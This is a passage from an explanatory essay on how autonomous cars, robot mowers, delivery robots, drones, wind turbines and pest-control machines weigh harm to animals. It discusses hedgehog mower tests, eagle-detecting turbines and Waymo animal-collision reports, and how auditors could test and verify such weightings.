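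A language model would usually be too slow to check a car's braking. If the check took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 14 m, nearly doubling the distance it needs to stop. Long constitutions make the delay worse, and the one with 128 rules ran to almost 300,000 characters. For cars, the check should therefore be short code that works with numbers:

```
take the movement that the learned planner proposes
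look for another movement that
    lowers an animal's chance of dying by at least 0.1
    and adds no more than R to the risk to people
if there is one, use it instead
```

With a suitable R, this check would make the car brake for a dog on an empty road but not when a motorcycle is close behind. It would also have kept the taxi in KitKat's case at the kerb, if the software had detected him and kept a record of where he was. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, the check needs its own detector, because the network may never produce a label such as "cat".

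The company still has to choose R, the 0.1 and the animals that count, but a regulator can read those choices and object to them. The check sets only a minimum. If the network brakes for dogs but never for foxes when the check doesn't require braking, a regulator won't find that difference in the code.

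## Mowers, delivery robots, drones, wind turbines and pest control machines

A robot mower can stop for a hedgehog without risking a collision with a vehicle behind it. Sparing an animal seldom endangers a person when the machine works in a garden, on a pavement, in the air or on a wind farm. The usual drawbacks are lost time, lower output or a damaged machine. A rule that people always come first therefore resolves very few of these cases. The German ethics commission's view that protecting highly developed animals takes priority over avoiding simple property damage would resolve more, although the commission wrote it for cars.

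The break-even calculation then needs only money:

break-even value of the animal = cost of the precaution ÷ deaths it prevents

Suppose a safer mower costs an extra $50 a year and prevents one hedgehog death in 20 years. It is worth buying if a hedgehog's life is worth more than $1,000. If running the old mower only in daylight gives the same protection at no cost, doing so is worthwhile as long as a hedgehog's life has any value.

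### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. Each model ran at four carcasses, from dependent young to large adults, with each carcass in three positions. In most of the 216 tests the mower started 3 m away, so its blades were at full speed when it reached the carcass.

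No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected young hedgehogs under 200 g at all, though some of these were small enough to lie beneath the blades unharmed. Many mowers nudged larger hedgehogs and turned away. Others drove over them, causing injuries ranging from small punctures to severed legs and a partial decapitation.

A mower that detects obstacles by touch needs the obstacle to push back, and a light animal may not push hard enough.

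Some models did no damage in any test, so design clearly matters, but it is less clear which features help. In the 2021 study, mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive did less harm. The result for pivoting blades is plausible because they fold away when they hit something harder than grass. But the researchers compared one feature at a time, and a feature can look protective because mowers that have it often have another feature that reduces harm.

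In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models on hedgehog carcasses weighing 250 to 600 g, placed in up to six positions. They allowed each model to have its own injury rate in their analysis and found no clear effect of any technical feature, but with only 147 tests they could have missed a real one. The risk of injury rose with the hedgehog's height up to about 7 cm and then fell.

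In one test, a mower turned away without touching the hedgehog carcass. When the researchers repeated the test, the same model drove onto it. They suspect that in the first test the mower had reacted to something larger in the background, such as their camera. The newer models generally did less harm than the older ones, which is encouraging, although the researchers tested 17 of the 19 models at the headquarters of Husqvarna, a mower manufacturer.

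The carcass tests measure the risk of injury once a mower reaches a hedgehog, but they give little indication of how often that happens in gardens, because live hedgehogs can run away. In *Facing Danger*, a companion study, researchers watched live hedgehogs meet a mower with its blades disarmed. Some ran, but the most common response, in 43 per cent of cases, was to stand upright with the snout tucked in.

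Anne Berger, who co-wrote the 2023 study, also collected reports of 370 hedgehogs found with cuts in Germany between June 2022 and September 2023. Nearly half of them died. Garden trimmers can cause similar wounds, so robot mowers may not have caused all of these injuries.

### A standard test and a clock

The 2023 paper proposes a standard safety test with hedgehog dummies, which would let shops label mowers. The tester places a dummy on a coconut mat 3 m in front of the mower and runs 60 trials with a dummy 7 cm high and 60 with one at least 10 cm high. Each set of 60 includes 20 trials in each of three positions. The researchers then grade every result.

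| Category | What the mower does | Consequence in the proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turns away without contact | Compatible with a "safe" label |
| 1 | Nudges the hedgehog and turns away | Compatible with a "safe" label |
| 2 | Tips or partly lifts the hedgehog, then turns away | Compatible with a "safe" label |
| 3 | Drives onto the hedgehog without breaking its skin | No "safe" label |
| 4 | Cuts the hedgehog | Fails |

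Rasmussen and colleagues chose 60 trials because, in their simulations, estimates of a mower's injury rate improved little after about 50. A single cut fails the model, so a mower that cuts 2 per cent of the dummies it meets would have only a 9 per cent chance of passing all 120 trials (0.98¹²⁰). But a mower that cuts 1 per cent would pass 30 per cent of the time, so a pass doesn't prove that a mower never injures hedgehogs.

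The test also leaves out the young hedgehogs that no mower detected in 2021. Restricting when mowers run protects them better than sensors do. Hedgehogs are active mainly at night, so the researchers advise owners to run mowers only in daylight and to check the lawn first. Cologne and some other German cities have banned robot mowers from running at night. Daytime mowing is less convenient for owners, because the family may want to use the lawn then.

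Many current mowers have cameras and software that recognises obstacles. These could work much better than the older systems, but manufacturers should have to show this in tests with dummies. The camera models tested in 2021 detected nothing in advance, and none of the models tested in 2023 had a camera. Meanwhile, manufacturers could make daylight mowing the default. This would protect hedgehogs even if owners don't know about the risk and never open the settings menu.

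### What the robot safety standard covers

Household robots meet pets every day. The main international standard for them is the International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014). It covers personal care robots that travel no faster than 20 km/h, such as mobile servants and devices that help people move. It deals mainly with human safety, but "where appropriate, it includes domestic animals or property", both of which it calls "safety-related objects".

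This standard gives robot makers who follow it a reason to consider the family cat, but it groups domestic animals with furniture and doesn't say whether a robot should damage a vase to avoid hurting the cat. Its scope mentions only domestic animals, so it doesn't cover a hedgehog that wanders onto the terrace. Tran and colleagues report the criticism that the standard treats animals much like static obstacles. A frightened cat may bolt into the robot's path, so a stopping distance of 10 cm that is safe for a table leg may not be safe for a cat.

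The revision appears to weaken even this protection. The scope of the draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends to professional service robots but no longer mentions animals, and it limits the document "primarily to human safety". "Primarily" leaves some room for other concerns, and a manufacturer could still include pets in its risk assessment, but a regulator who wanted to require this would have less text to cite. ISO had a final draft in the approval phase by June 2026.

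Like the 2014 edition, the draft excludes flying robots. It also excludes mowers that another standard covers, which is why Rasmussen and colleagues want their hedgehog test in the European safety protocol for mowers.

### Delivery robots and dogs

Delivery robots travel at walking pace and rarely injure dogs, but can frighten them. Tran and colleagues summarise a survey in which owners described how 212 dogs reacted to a grocery store's delivery robots. At the first meeting, 61 per cent were neutral, 8 per cent avoided the robot and 9 per cent were hostile.

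Most dogs seem to cope well. But about 40 per cent of those that reacted badly, roughly 14 of the 212 dogs, didn't improve at later meetings, so a company can't assume that every dog will get used to its robots. The figures come from owners, who may overlook quieter signs of stress, such as freezing.

Guide dogs raise a different problem because a person depends on what the dog does. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Haben Girma (2020), who is deafblind, describes meeting a Starship robot in Mountain View, California. She stopped and turned round to see how it would respond to her and her guide dog, Mylo. The robot halted about a foot from Mylo's nose and stayed there. Mylo tensed, then relaxed and sat down. Girma waited for the robot to back up and finally walked around it, which a person using a wheelchair might not have been able to do.

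For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 people with visual impairments about robots. One had heard of "stalemates" in which neither the guide dog nor the robot would move over, though she hadn't experienced one herself. Another worried that her dog might walk into a robot.

Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) says that guide dogs don't react to its robots at all, based on tests with the British charity Guide Dogs. Verdict, a news site, reports that all the dogs in a pilot with the charity stayed calm, but that most of them stopped before the robot reached them. Stopping is a reaction, and it could explain the stalemates, since a dog and a robot that stop for each other can block the pavement.

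A robot therefore needs a rule for giving way as well as a rule against collisions. When a Starship robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, a human operator already takes over and reverses the robot out of the way. Starship could do the same for guide dogs. If the manoeuvre takes 20 seconds and the operator earns $20 an hour, each encounter would add about 11 cents in wages. The dog, its handler and other pedestrians would all benefit, so it is hard to see a good argument against it.

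### Drones

A drone can harm a bird without touching it. In May 2021 a drone crashed in the Bolsa Chica reserve in southern California, where thousands of elegant terns were nesting on the ground. The colony fled and abandoned at least 1,500 eggs. A flight planner that counted only the risk of hitting a bird would have rated this flight almost harmless.

Drones and birds do collide, sometimes because the bird attacks. In the online videos that Tran and colleagues collected, birds of prey, kangaroos and several other animals attacked drones. In 2021 the delivery company Wing suspended flights to a suburb of Canberra because nesting ravens were attacking its drones. The pause protected both the ravens and Wing's property, but customers there could not get coffee delivered by drone while it lasted.

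How strongly animals respond depends on the species and on how the drone approaches. Vas and colleagues (2015) flew a small drone towards mallards, flamingos and greenshanks 204 times. In 80 per cent of the flights, the drone came within 4 m of the birds without any visible reaction. Its speed and colour made no measurable difference, but the birds reacted more when it approached from directly above. The researchers advised pilots to launch at least 100 m away and not to approach vertically.

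Four metres would be dangerous as a general rule. Tran and colleagues cite research in which hoofed mammals reacted more strongly to low flights and repeated passes, and elephants seemed uncomfortable with the noise. Animals can also be stressed without showing it. Ditmer and colleagues fitted wild black bears in Minnesota with heart monitors and flew drones over them. The bears rarely moved away, but one bear's heart rate rose by 123 beats per minute. Software that makes a drone back off only when an animal runs would treat that bear as undisturbed.

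Drones usually disturb animals less when they fly higher. In open air, sound falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so compared with a drone at 30 m, one at 60 m is 6 decibels quieter on the ground and one at 120 m is 12 decibels quieter. If a delivery drone climbs and descends at 3 m per second, cruising at 60 m instead of 30 adds about 20 seconds to a trip, which most companies could easily accept. But the drone still has to come low to drop its parcel, so if there is a nest in the garden, the choice of drop-off point matters more than the cruising height.

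Aviation law in the United States and the European Union also keeps most drones below about 120 m to keep them clear of crewed aircraft, but this keeps them closer to animals on the ground. Some wildlife rules ban drones from whole areas. The US National Park Service banned them from most of its land in 2014, partly because they had disturbed wildlife. In a Reddit post that Tran and colleagues found, a lawyer who specialises in hunting warned that following animals with a drone could count as illegal harassment under state law.

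An automated drone can follow such rules more reliably than a hobbyist who hasn't read them. Its operator can load a map of nesting colonies and keep the drone out of the airspace around them during the breeding season. Like the mower's clock, this works even if the drone's cameras detect no terns.

### Wind turbines that stop for eagles

The tips of a large turbine's blades can travel at almost 300 km/h, and an eagle watching the ground for prey may fly into them. In 2013 a subsidiary of Duke Energy pleaded guilty over the deaths of 14 golden eagles and 149 other protected birds at two wind farms in Wyoming and agreed to pay $1 million. One of the farms, Top of the World, later installed IdentiFlight, a camera system that stops turbines when an eagle approaches.

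The system has cameras on towers that cover the sky in all directions. When they detect a moving object, a second pair of cameras follows it and measures its distance, and software classifies it. If the software identifies an eagle on course for a turbine, it sends that turbine a command to stop. If the blades take 30 seconds to slow down and the eagle flies at 15 m per second, the system has to send the command while the bird is at least 450 m away.

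In an early test published in 2018, McClure and colleagues found that the software misclassified 6 per cent of eagles as other birds and 28 per cent of other birds as eagles. That imbalance makes sense because a turbine can kill an eagle the software misses, while stopping for a hawk loses only a few minutes of electricity and may save the hawk.

In 2021 McClure and colleagues estimated how many eagles the system had saved. They compared deaths at Top of the World before and after its installation with deaths over the same period at a nearby wind farm without it. Deaths fell by 63 per cent at the first site and rose by 113 per cent at the second. The calculation divides one change by the other:

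(1 − 0.63) ÷ (1 + 1.13) = 0.37 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 0.17

On this estimate, the cameras cut deaths by about 82 per cent compared with what would have happened without them. If deaths at the comparison site had stayed level, the estimated reduction would have been 63 per cent. The method assumes that whatever raised deaths at the comparison site would also have raised them at the site with cameras, and a single pair of sites can't show whether that is true.

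Huso and Dalthorp reanalysed the data in 2023 and found little evidence that the system had reduced eagle deaths. McClure and colleagues replied that the reanalysis had ignored relevant data and included observations that didn't belong. They had also published a second analysis in 2022, using a different statistical method, that supported their original conclusion.

Small numbers make such disputes hard to settle. Suppose the number of dead eagles found falls from 20 to 8 after the change at the site with cameras, but rises from 4 to 8 at the other site. The best estimate is an 80 per cent reduction, but chance could easily shift counts this small, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 14 per cent reduction to a 95 per cent one. The real uncertainty would be greater, because searchers miss some carcasses and have to estimate how many. The interval that McClure and colleagues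 first reported, from 75 to 89 per cent, looks too narrow for such rare events. Still, little evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none.

An operator has to decide before the statisticians agree, and the value of the lost electricity helps. Imagine a wind farm with 100 turbines that each produce 1 MW on average. If every turbine stops 500 times a year for four minutes, it stands still for about 33 hours, or 0.4 per cent of the year. The farm loses about 3,300 MWh, worth roughly $133,000 at $40 per MWh. If 10 eagles a year would otherwise die there, the cost per eagle saved depends on which estimate is right:

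| Reduction in deaths | Eagles saved per year | Lost electricity per eagle saved |
|---|---|---|
| 82 per cent | 8.2 | $16,000 |
| 14 per cent | 1.4 | $95,000 |

These figures leave out the price of the cameras and the effects of replacing the lost power. If gas plants replaced that power, they would emit about 1,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which harms people and other animals. Saving an eagle for $16,000 costs less than the $27,751 at which American road planners value an elk. If saving an eagle costs $95,000, the company might protect more eagles by spending the money elsewhere, for example on making power lines safer.

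Wind turbines can sometimes kill fewer bats without having to detect them. Many bats die on calm nights in late summer and autumn, when turbines produce little power. Arnett and colleagues set turbines in Pennsylvania to start turning only in stronger wind on such nights. Bat deaths fell by between 44 and 93 per cent, and the lost output would have been at most 1 per cent of the yearly total, so even someone who gives a bat very little weight could support the change.

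### Machines built to kill animals

Coghlan and Parker distinguish unintentional from intentional harm to animals, and note that intentional harm can be legal. Pest control machines cause intentional harm, because their designers want them to recognise animals in order to kill them. A precaution that spares those animals defeats the machine's purpose.

Australia has gone furthest in automating pest control. The Felixer is a device that automatically identifies and poisons feral cats. Cats have helped drive more than 20 Australian mammal species to extinction, and conservationists use the device where small native mammals are struggling to survive. In a trial that Moseby and colleagues published in 2020, the number of cats in a fenced area of 2,600 hectares in South Australia fell by about two-thirds when 20 devices ran there for six weeks.

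Engineers at the Queensland University of Technology built underwater robots to kill crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on the Great Barrier Reef. The university reported that its RangerBot identified the starfish with more than 99 per cent accuracy. In New Zealand, the company Aeronavics has been developing a drone that would find possums and drop poison for them without a pilot. The country aims to eradicate possums, rats, stoats and some other introduced predators by 2050, and added feral cats to the list in 2025.

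A machine that identifies animals with 99 per cent accuracy can still kill many by mistake, because most of the animals it meets may not be targets. Suppose it meets 1,000 animals, of which 20 are targets, and classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It kills about 20 targets and about 10 other animals, so about a third of the animals it kills are not targets. To reduce that share to about one in 20, it would have to spare 99.9 per cent of the other animals. Regulators should therefore ask for the share of targets the machine misses, the share of other animals it attacks, and a count of the animals of each species where it will operate.

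A pest control machine that can't tell whether an animal is a target should leave it alone, unlike a car, which brakes when it can't tell whether a shape is a child or a dog. The designers of COTSbot, an earlier starfish-killing robot, had it photograph doubtful cases for a person to check. This is easy with a starfish, which will probably still be nearby after the check. A cat will have gone, so a machine that targets cats has to miss some of them to avoid killing other animals.

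A machine built to kill feral cats will also kill pet cats, even if its software identifies cats perfectly, because the two have the same shape. Keeping the machines far from houses lowers that risk, but a lost pet could still walk past one.

The conservation case for killing a feral cat can rest on total suffering as well as on ecosystems, because one cat kills hundreds of animals a year, many of them sentient. Selective machines may also be better than the methods they replace. Poison bait spread over a wide area kills whatever eats it, including kea, New Zealand's native mountain parrots. A drone that reliably gave poison only to possums would be safer for kea.

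Under animal rights views such as Regan's, people may not kill a cat or a possum for the good of a species. The animal has done nothing wrong by hunting or eating leaves, and people brought its ancestors to the country. Better recognition doesn't answer this objection, because a machine that never misidentifies an animal still kills the cats or possums it was built to kill. The poison may also take hours to work, which should trouble even people who accept the killing.

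Conservationists can reply that the prey are individuals too, and that people who introduced the cats are responsible for the harm the cats do to prey. This serious reply is strongest where killing predators demonstrably saves many animals, and weaker where new cats soon move in, because the killing then has to continue indefinitely. Fences and fertility control avoid some of the conflict, but fences are expensive over large areas, and no method of fertility control yet works on feral cats at that scale.

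The objection is much weaker for starfish, because they have no brain and the evidence that they can feel pain is weak. A city or park authority could reasonably approve a starfish robot and refuse a cat-killing device, or require much stronger proof that the cat-killing device works. Automation also makes killing cheaper and removes the person who would see each animal die. Limiting an approval to one reserve and one season, with a cap on the number of non-target animals killed, would make it harder for the practice to spread simply because the machines are already there.

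## How a weighting can be tested and audited

A limit on how many non-target animals a machine may kill, or a car company's promise to brake for dogs, has little effect unless somebody checks what the machine does. In an audit, someone other than the developers checks whether a machine follows its stated rule. No driverless-car company appears to have published a rule for animals detailed enough to audit, so the first step would be to write one.

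### What an auditor needs

An auditor can test a rule only if it is specific enough for a car to break. "We take care around animals" is too vague because almost any behaviour is compatible with it. An auditor could test a rule that the car brakes hard for any animal the size of a cat or larger when braking adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring a person. The company would also have to list the animals the rule covers and explain what the car does when it can't identify one.

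The auditor then needs records of individual encounters. This table shows what they might contain, with invented entries.

| Record | Example entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Version 12, added risk limit 1 in 100,000 | To know what the car should have done |
| Animal classes | Dog, cat, deer, other animal | To find out how the rule treats a fox |
| Perception log | Dog 60 per cent, bag 40 per cent, first detected at 31 m | To tell a failure of detection from a low priority |
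| Movements considered | Keep speed, brake gently, brake hard, with estimated risks | To find out why the car didn't brake hard |
| Response after contact | Jolt registered, car stopped after 40 m | To check whether anyone could help the animal |
| Change record | Detector retrained on 3 March | To connect a change in behaviour to an update |

In KitKat's case, a perception log would show whether the car ever detected him. A car that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have no list of movements to record, so an auditor would have to rely more on tests.

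An audit applies only to the software version tested, because updates and retraining can change a fleet's behaviour. The main tests should therefore be repeated after each major update.

### A checklist of harms

Coghlan and Parker sort the ways AI can harm animals into five categories. They leave open how much animals count, so people who disagree about that can use the same list. The questions in the last column apply their categories to machines that move.

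| Category | One of their examples | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, illegal or condemned | Poachers hack conservation drones to find animals | Could someone use the machine or its data to hunt? |
| Intentional, legal | AI helps farms confine animals more closely | Does the machine harm only the animals its permit covers? |
| Unintentional, direct | Developers don't program self-driving cars to avoid small animals | Does the machine avoid animals when it safely can? |
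| Unintentional, indirect | Energy use and electronic waste destroy habitat | Does the fleet move traffic onto roads through habitat? |
| Forgone benefits | Drug companies don't invest in AI for veterinary medicine | Could the fleet cheaply warn other drivers about deer? |

Braking tests cover only the third of Coghlan and Parker's categories. Within that category, they separate a lack of consideration for animals from mistakes in operation, which need different remedies. A car that hits squirrels needs a new rule if its developers never meant it to avoid them, but it probably needs a better detector if they did.

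The last category is open-ended, because a company could always do more for animals. An auditor could limit it to measures that cost less than a set amount, such as sharing deer warnings that the cars' sensors already make possible.

### Tests on a track

Animal dummies already exist. In 2001 Magnus Gens, a Swedish engineer, built a moose dummy out of rubber plates so that researchers could study how hitting a moose affects a car. The Austrian company 4activeSystems sells soft animal dummies for testing automatic braking, and researchers have proposed hedgehog dummies for testing mowers.

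Car rating programmes give manufacturers little reason to test how their cars respond to animals. Euro NCAP, the main European programme, tests automatic braking with dummy cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. IIHS runs similar tests in the United States. Neither appears to score a car's response to an animal.

A track test could have four steps:

1. The auditor chooses the dummies, speeds and light levels, for example a cat, a dog and a deer at three speeds in daylight, under street lamps and in the dark.
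2. A motorised platform moves the dummy into the lane when the car is a set distance away.
3. Instruments record when the car starts to brake and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy.
4. The auditor repeats the test with a soft dummy motorcycle following close behind the car.

The distance in the second step determines what the test measures. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car that reacts in 0.2 s can stop in about 15 m. If the dummy appears 20 m ahead, the car should avoid it. If it appears 10 m ahead, even this car will hit it at about 32 km/h, so the auditor should compare impact speeds instead of counting hits.

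Testing three dummies at three speeds and three light levels, with each dummy both standing and crossing, makes 54 combinations. Repeating each combination 20 times would require 1,080 runs, or 180 hours at ten minutes each. A car that avoided the dummy in all 20 runs of one combination could still have a true hit rate of up to about 14 per cent.

The first three steps mostly test detection, because braking endangers nobody when there is nothing behind the car. The fourth step begins to test the weighting. Moving the motorcycle a metre at a time through hundreds of runs would be slow, but a simulator can do it overnight.

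### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

To find the point at which the car changes its action, the auditor can simulate an encounter with the same road, speed and distance each time, changing only the animal or only the risk to people.

Suppose hard braking lowers a dog's chance of dying by 0.6. The car brakes hard when the road behind it is empty. The auditor then adds a simulated vehicle behind the car and moves it closer, which raises the added risk of a serious injury from braking. The car still brakes hard when that risk is 1 in 20,000, but not when it is 1 in 10,000. By testing values in between, the auditor finds that the car's choice changes at about 1 in 15,000. At this break-even point, the car's implicit weight for a dog's death is (1/15,000) ÷ 0.6, or about 1/9,000 of a serious injury.

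Next, the auditor replaces the dog with a fox of the same size on the same path, and then with a cardboard box. For the box, the 0.6 is the reduction in the chance of hitting it hard. These results are invented.

| Object | Added risk at which the car stops braking hard | Implicit weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 in 15,000 | 1/9,000 |
| Fox | 1 in 150,000 | 1/90,000 |
| Cardboard box | 1 in 300,000 | 1/180,000 |

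This car gives a fox a tenth of a dog's weight. The box shows that about half of the fox's weight is what the car would give any object of that size, so the fox gets even less for being an animal. A company that claimed to treat all mid-sized animals alike would fail this test, even if its code never mentioned foxes.

A weight calculated only from the software's actions can be wrong if the software misjudges risk. If it overestimates the danger from behind tenfold, it will stop braking for the dog when the true danger is a tenth of the level its weighting implies, and the auditor will calculate a weight ten times too low. The auditor therefore needs the software's risk estimates as well as its actions.

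Running the simulation in two ways helps separate ranking errors from detection errors. In the first run, the auditor gives the planning software the correct label, "fox", and the animal's position. In the second, the software works from simulated camera and lidar data. If the car brakes in the first run but not the second, the problem is detection.

A learned system may not switch between braking and continuing at a single level of risk. A car could brake at a risk of 1 in 20,000, keep going at 1 in 15,000 and brake again at 1 in 12,000. No single weight describes this behavior, so an auditor should report the inconsistency rather than average the results. Simulated animals may also look or move differently from real ones, so some cases need to be repeated on a track.

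### What federal crash reports record

The third kind of test uses real collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. By early December 2025, it had recorded at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo's cars. At least four more happened in the first half of 2026.

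The website Platform Aeronaut publishes readable copies of the reports. Its *Report 30270-13663* describes a Waymo hitting a raccoon at 49 mph in Del Valle, Texas, in January 2026. *Report 30270-15249* covers a deer hit at 48 mph in Burlingame, California, that May, and *Report 30270-15002* covers a domestic animal hit at 28 mph in Los Angeles the same month.

The fourth collision was with a dog in San Francisco in June. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), the dog came out from between two parked cars at 11:18 p.m. The Waymo was travelling at 16 mph and had begun to slow and move left when the dog ran into its front right side. The dog's leash ended up under the tyre. The dog was injured, but the entry for injury severity is "Property Damage. No Injured Reported".

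The reports have an "Animal" entry for what the car hit, but the species appears only in the written description, where Waymo often writes just "domestic animal". Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270* uses that phrase for a November 2025 collision in San Francisco, probably the one with the dog in the Western Addition. An auditor who wanted to know whether the cars hit cats more often than dogs would have to ask Waymo.

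The descriptions can still reveal patterns. In September 2025, Waymo's cars hit two domestic animals at night on narrow streets in Austin, one at 26 mph (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11840*) and one at 16 mph (*Report 30270-11698*). Both animals had emerged from beside parked vehicles, like the dog in June. These three cases suggest a useful track test, in which the dummy is hidden between parked cars and the car being tested chooses its own speed, though they don't prove a fault.

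### Why the count is uncertain

A count of 14 collisions is only a rough guide to the underlying rate, because the same fleet driving the same distance could easily have had 9 or 21 by chance. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about 7.7 to 23.5. An average of 7.7 would produce 14 or more collisions only 2.5 per cent of the time, and an average of 23.5 would produce 14 or fewer just as rarely.

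The interval doesn't account for unreported collisions. If companies reported only one in five collisions, the best estimate would rise to 70 and the interval to about 38 to 117.

Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report any property damage, however small. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they now have to report damage of $1,000 or less only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the changes dropped some reports without properly addressing underreporting.

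The new threshold probably makes little difference to animal collisions, because most involve only one vehicle. The definition of a crash matters more, which NHTSA gives as an impact with another road user or property that causes property damage, injury or death. Its examples of road users are vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and its definition of a vulnerable road user covers only people. A pet dog is legally property, but a company could reasonably conclude that it need not report running over a pigeon, since the pigeon isn't property and the impact doesn't damage the vehicle.

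The duty to report also begins only when a company learns of the collision. A news story or a complaint is enough, but if the car doesn't detect the collision and nobody sees it, the company has no duty to report it.

A rough calculation suggests how much the reports may miss. Drivers in the United States hit about 96 million birds a year, by the lower estimate given earlier, and drive about 3.3 trillion miles. That is about 29 birds per million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, so at that rate they would have hit nearly 8,000 birds. The real number is probably much lower, because the cars mostly drive slowly in cities, but very unlikely to be close to zero.

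### Is there a human baseline?

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers over those 271 million miles. The comparison still covers only crashes that injure people or involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

According to the notes to its published data, Waymo (2025) has no separate crash category for animals. It sorts crashes by whether they involve a cyclist, motorcycle, pedestrian, single vehicle or one of several kinds of contact between vehicles. Until 2025 it also compared its vehicles with human drivers on all crashes that caused any damage, which would have included many animal collisions. It already considered the human figures for that comparison its least trustworthy, and it dropped the comparison after the reporting rules changed.

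Waymo also records whether a collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and it put three small-animal collisions in that group. This measure is almost useless for judging harm to animals. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 20 kg dog at 30 mph and they move on together, the car slows by about 0.3 mph and the dog speeds up by nearly 30. Waymo excludes motorcycle crashes from this group, presumably because a light touch can injure a rider, and the same reasoning applies to a dog.

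The best independent comparison has the same gap. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and used the descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. It found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate. Few people call the police about a dead squirrel, so this method would exclude most collisions with small animals even if the records included them.

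Figures for how often human drivers hit animals depend heavily on who collects them. The next table shows the national totals given earlier divided by 3.3 trillion miles.

| What is counted | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|
| Animal collisions in federal reports on Waymo | At least 0.07 |
| Human drivers, animal crashes reported to police | 0.11 |
| Human drivers, animal insurance claims | 0.5 |
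| Human drivers, estimated bird collisions | 29 |

It would be unfair to use the first two rows to argue that Waymo's cars hit fewer animals than human drivers do, or the first and last to argue that they hit hardly any. Most of the police reports and claims involve deer, which are rare in central San Francisco, and the federal total includes some collisions with a safety driver at the wheel, while the mileage covers only driving without one. Waymo found that adjusting for where its cars drive raised the human benchmarks for crashes in general by 18 to 29 per cent, and the adjustment for deer could be far larger.

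A fair baseline would need human-driven cars with similar cameras on the same streets, and the same definition of a collision. If such cars hit one cat or dog per million miles, they would have to drive 20 million miles to record 20 collisions. A comparison based on so few collisions would still be imprecise. If one fleet has 14 collisions and another has 7 over the same distance, the second fleet's true rate could be anything from 83 per cent lower to 32 per cent higher.

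Near misses would provide answers sooner, because there are many more of them. They would also show how often the cars meet animals, which matters because a fleet that hits 5 animals in 1,000 encounters is doing much better than one that hits 5 in 100. But NHTSA has decided for now not to require near-miss reports or total mileage because of the extra work for companies, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency explained that the federal reporting system exists to find defects and does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, and NHTSA can reconsider this when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to.

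### Who should do the checking

The company has an interest in the result of an audit, but the audit needs its cooperation because it has the logs and understands the software. For example, outsiders can't check Waymo's simulation of the 2023 dog collision without Waymo's data.

A regulator can demand such data. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a formal evaluation of the company's driving system. It can also seek fines of up to $27,874 a day from companies that don't report crashes properly. But its legal task is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause, which in practice means harm to people, so it would probably need new instructions from Congress to audit how a driving system weighs harm to animals such as squirrels.

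NHTSA also rejected calls for independent verification of crash reports, partly because verification would delay the reports. The agency already compares them with police records, news stories and complaints. This is a reasonable check for crashes that injure people, but a weaker one for crashes that kill cats, because police rarely write reports about them.

Independent bodies can fill part of the gap. IIHS has the test tracks and the expertise, but it is funded by insurers, who lose far more money on deer than on hedgehogs. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and lists ducks among the parties harmed in the Avride case, where a federal report would probably have recorded property damage at most. But its coverage depends on people noticing and reporting an incident, and harm to a rat would probably not have drawn the four news reports that the duck did.

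In *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, Parker and Coghlan propose permanent institutions to represent animals in decisions about AI. They also want developers to assess risks from the animals' point of view.

People who speak for animals disagree with each other. A cat charity and a bird conservation group, for example, may want opposite things for a cat that roams at night. Without settling such disputes, a representative for animals could still choose some of the test species, read the logs and publish objections. Choosing species is probably the most useful of these tasks, because testers would otherwise be likely to pick dogs and deer. The regulator could force companies to hand over data, and an independent laboratory could run the tests.

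### Should companies publish their weights?

*According to Whose Morals?* (2025) says that people need to know which principles a car follows and be able to agree to them. That is a good reason to publish a rule for weighing animals, since residents can't object to a priority they don't know about.

Companies have some reason to hesitate to publish the weights they give animals. Newspapers could present any weight above zero as a willingness to injure people for the sake of dogs, and a low one as cruelty. A weight can also mislead on its own, because two cars that give cats the same weight will behave differently if one detects fewer cats.

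A company could publish its rule, risk limits and test results, and show the detailed logs only to auditors. Crash reports already work partly like this, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential. Only the description names the animal's species, so an audit of animal collisions would need access to it.

### Passing by recognising the test

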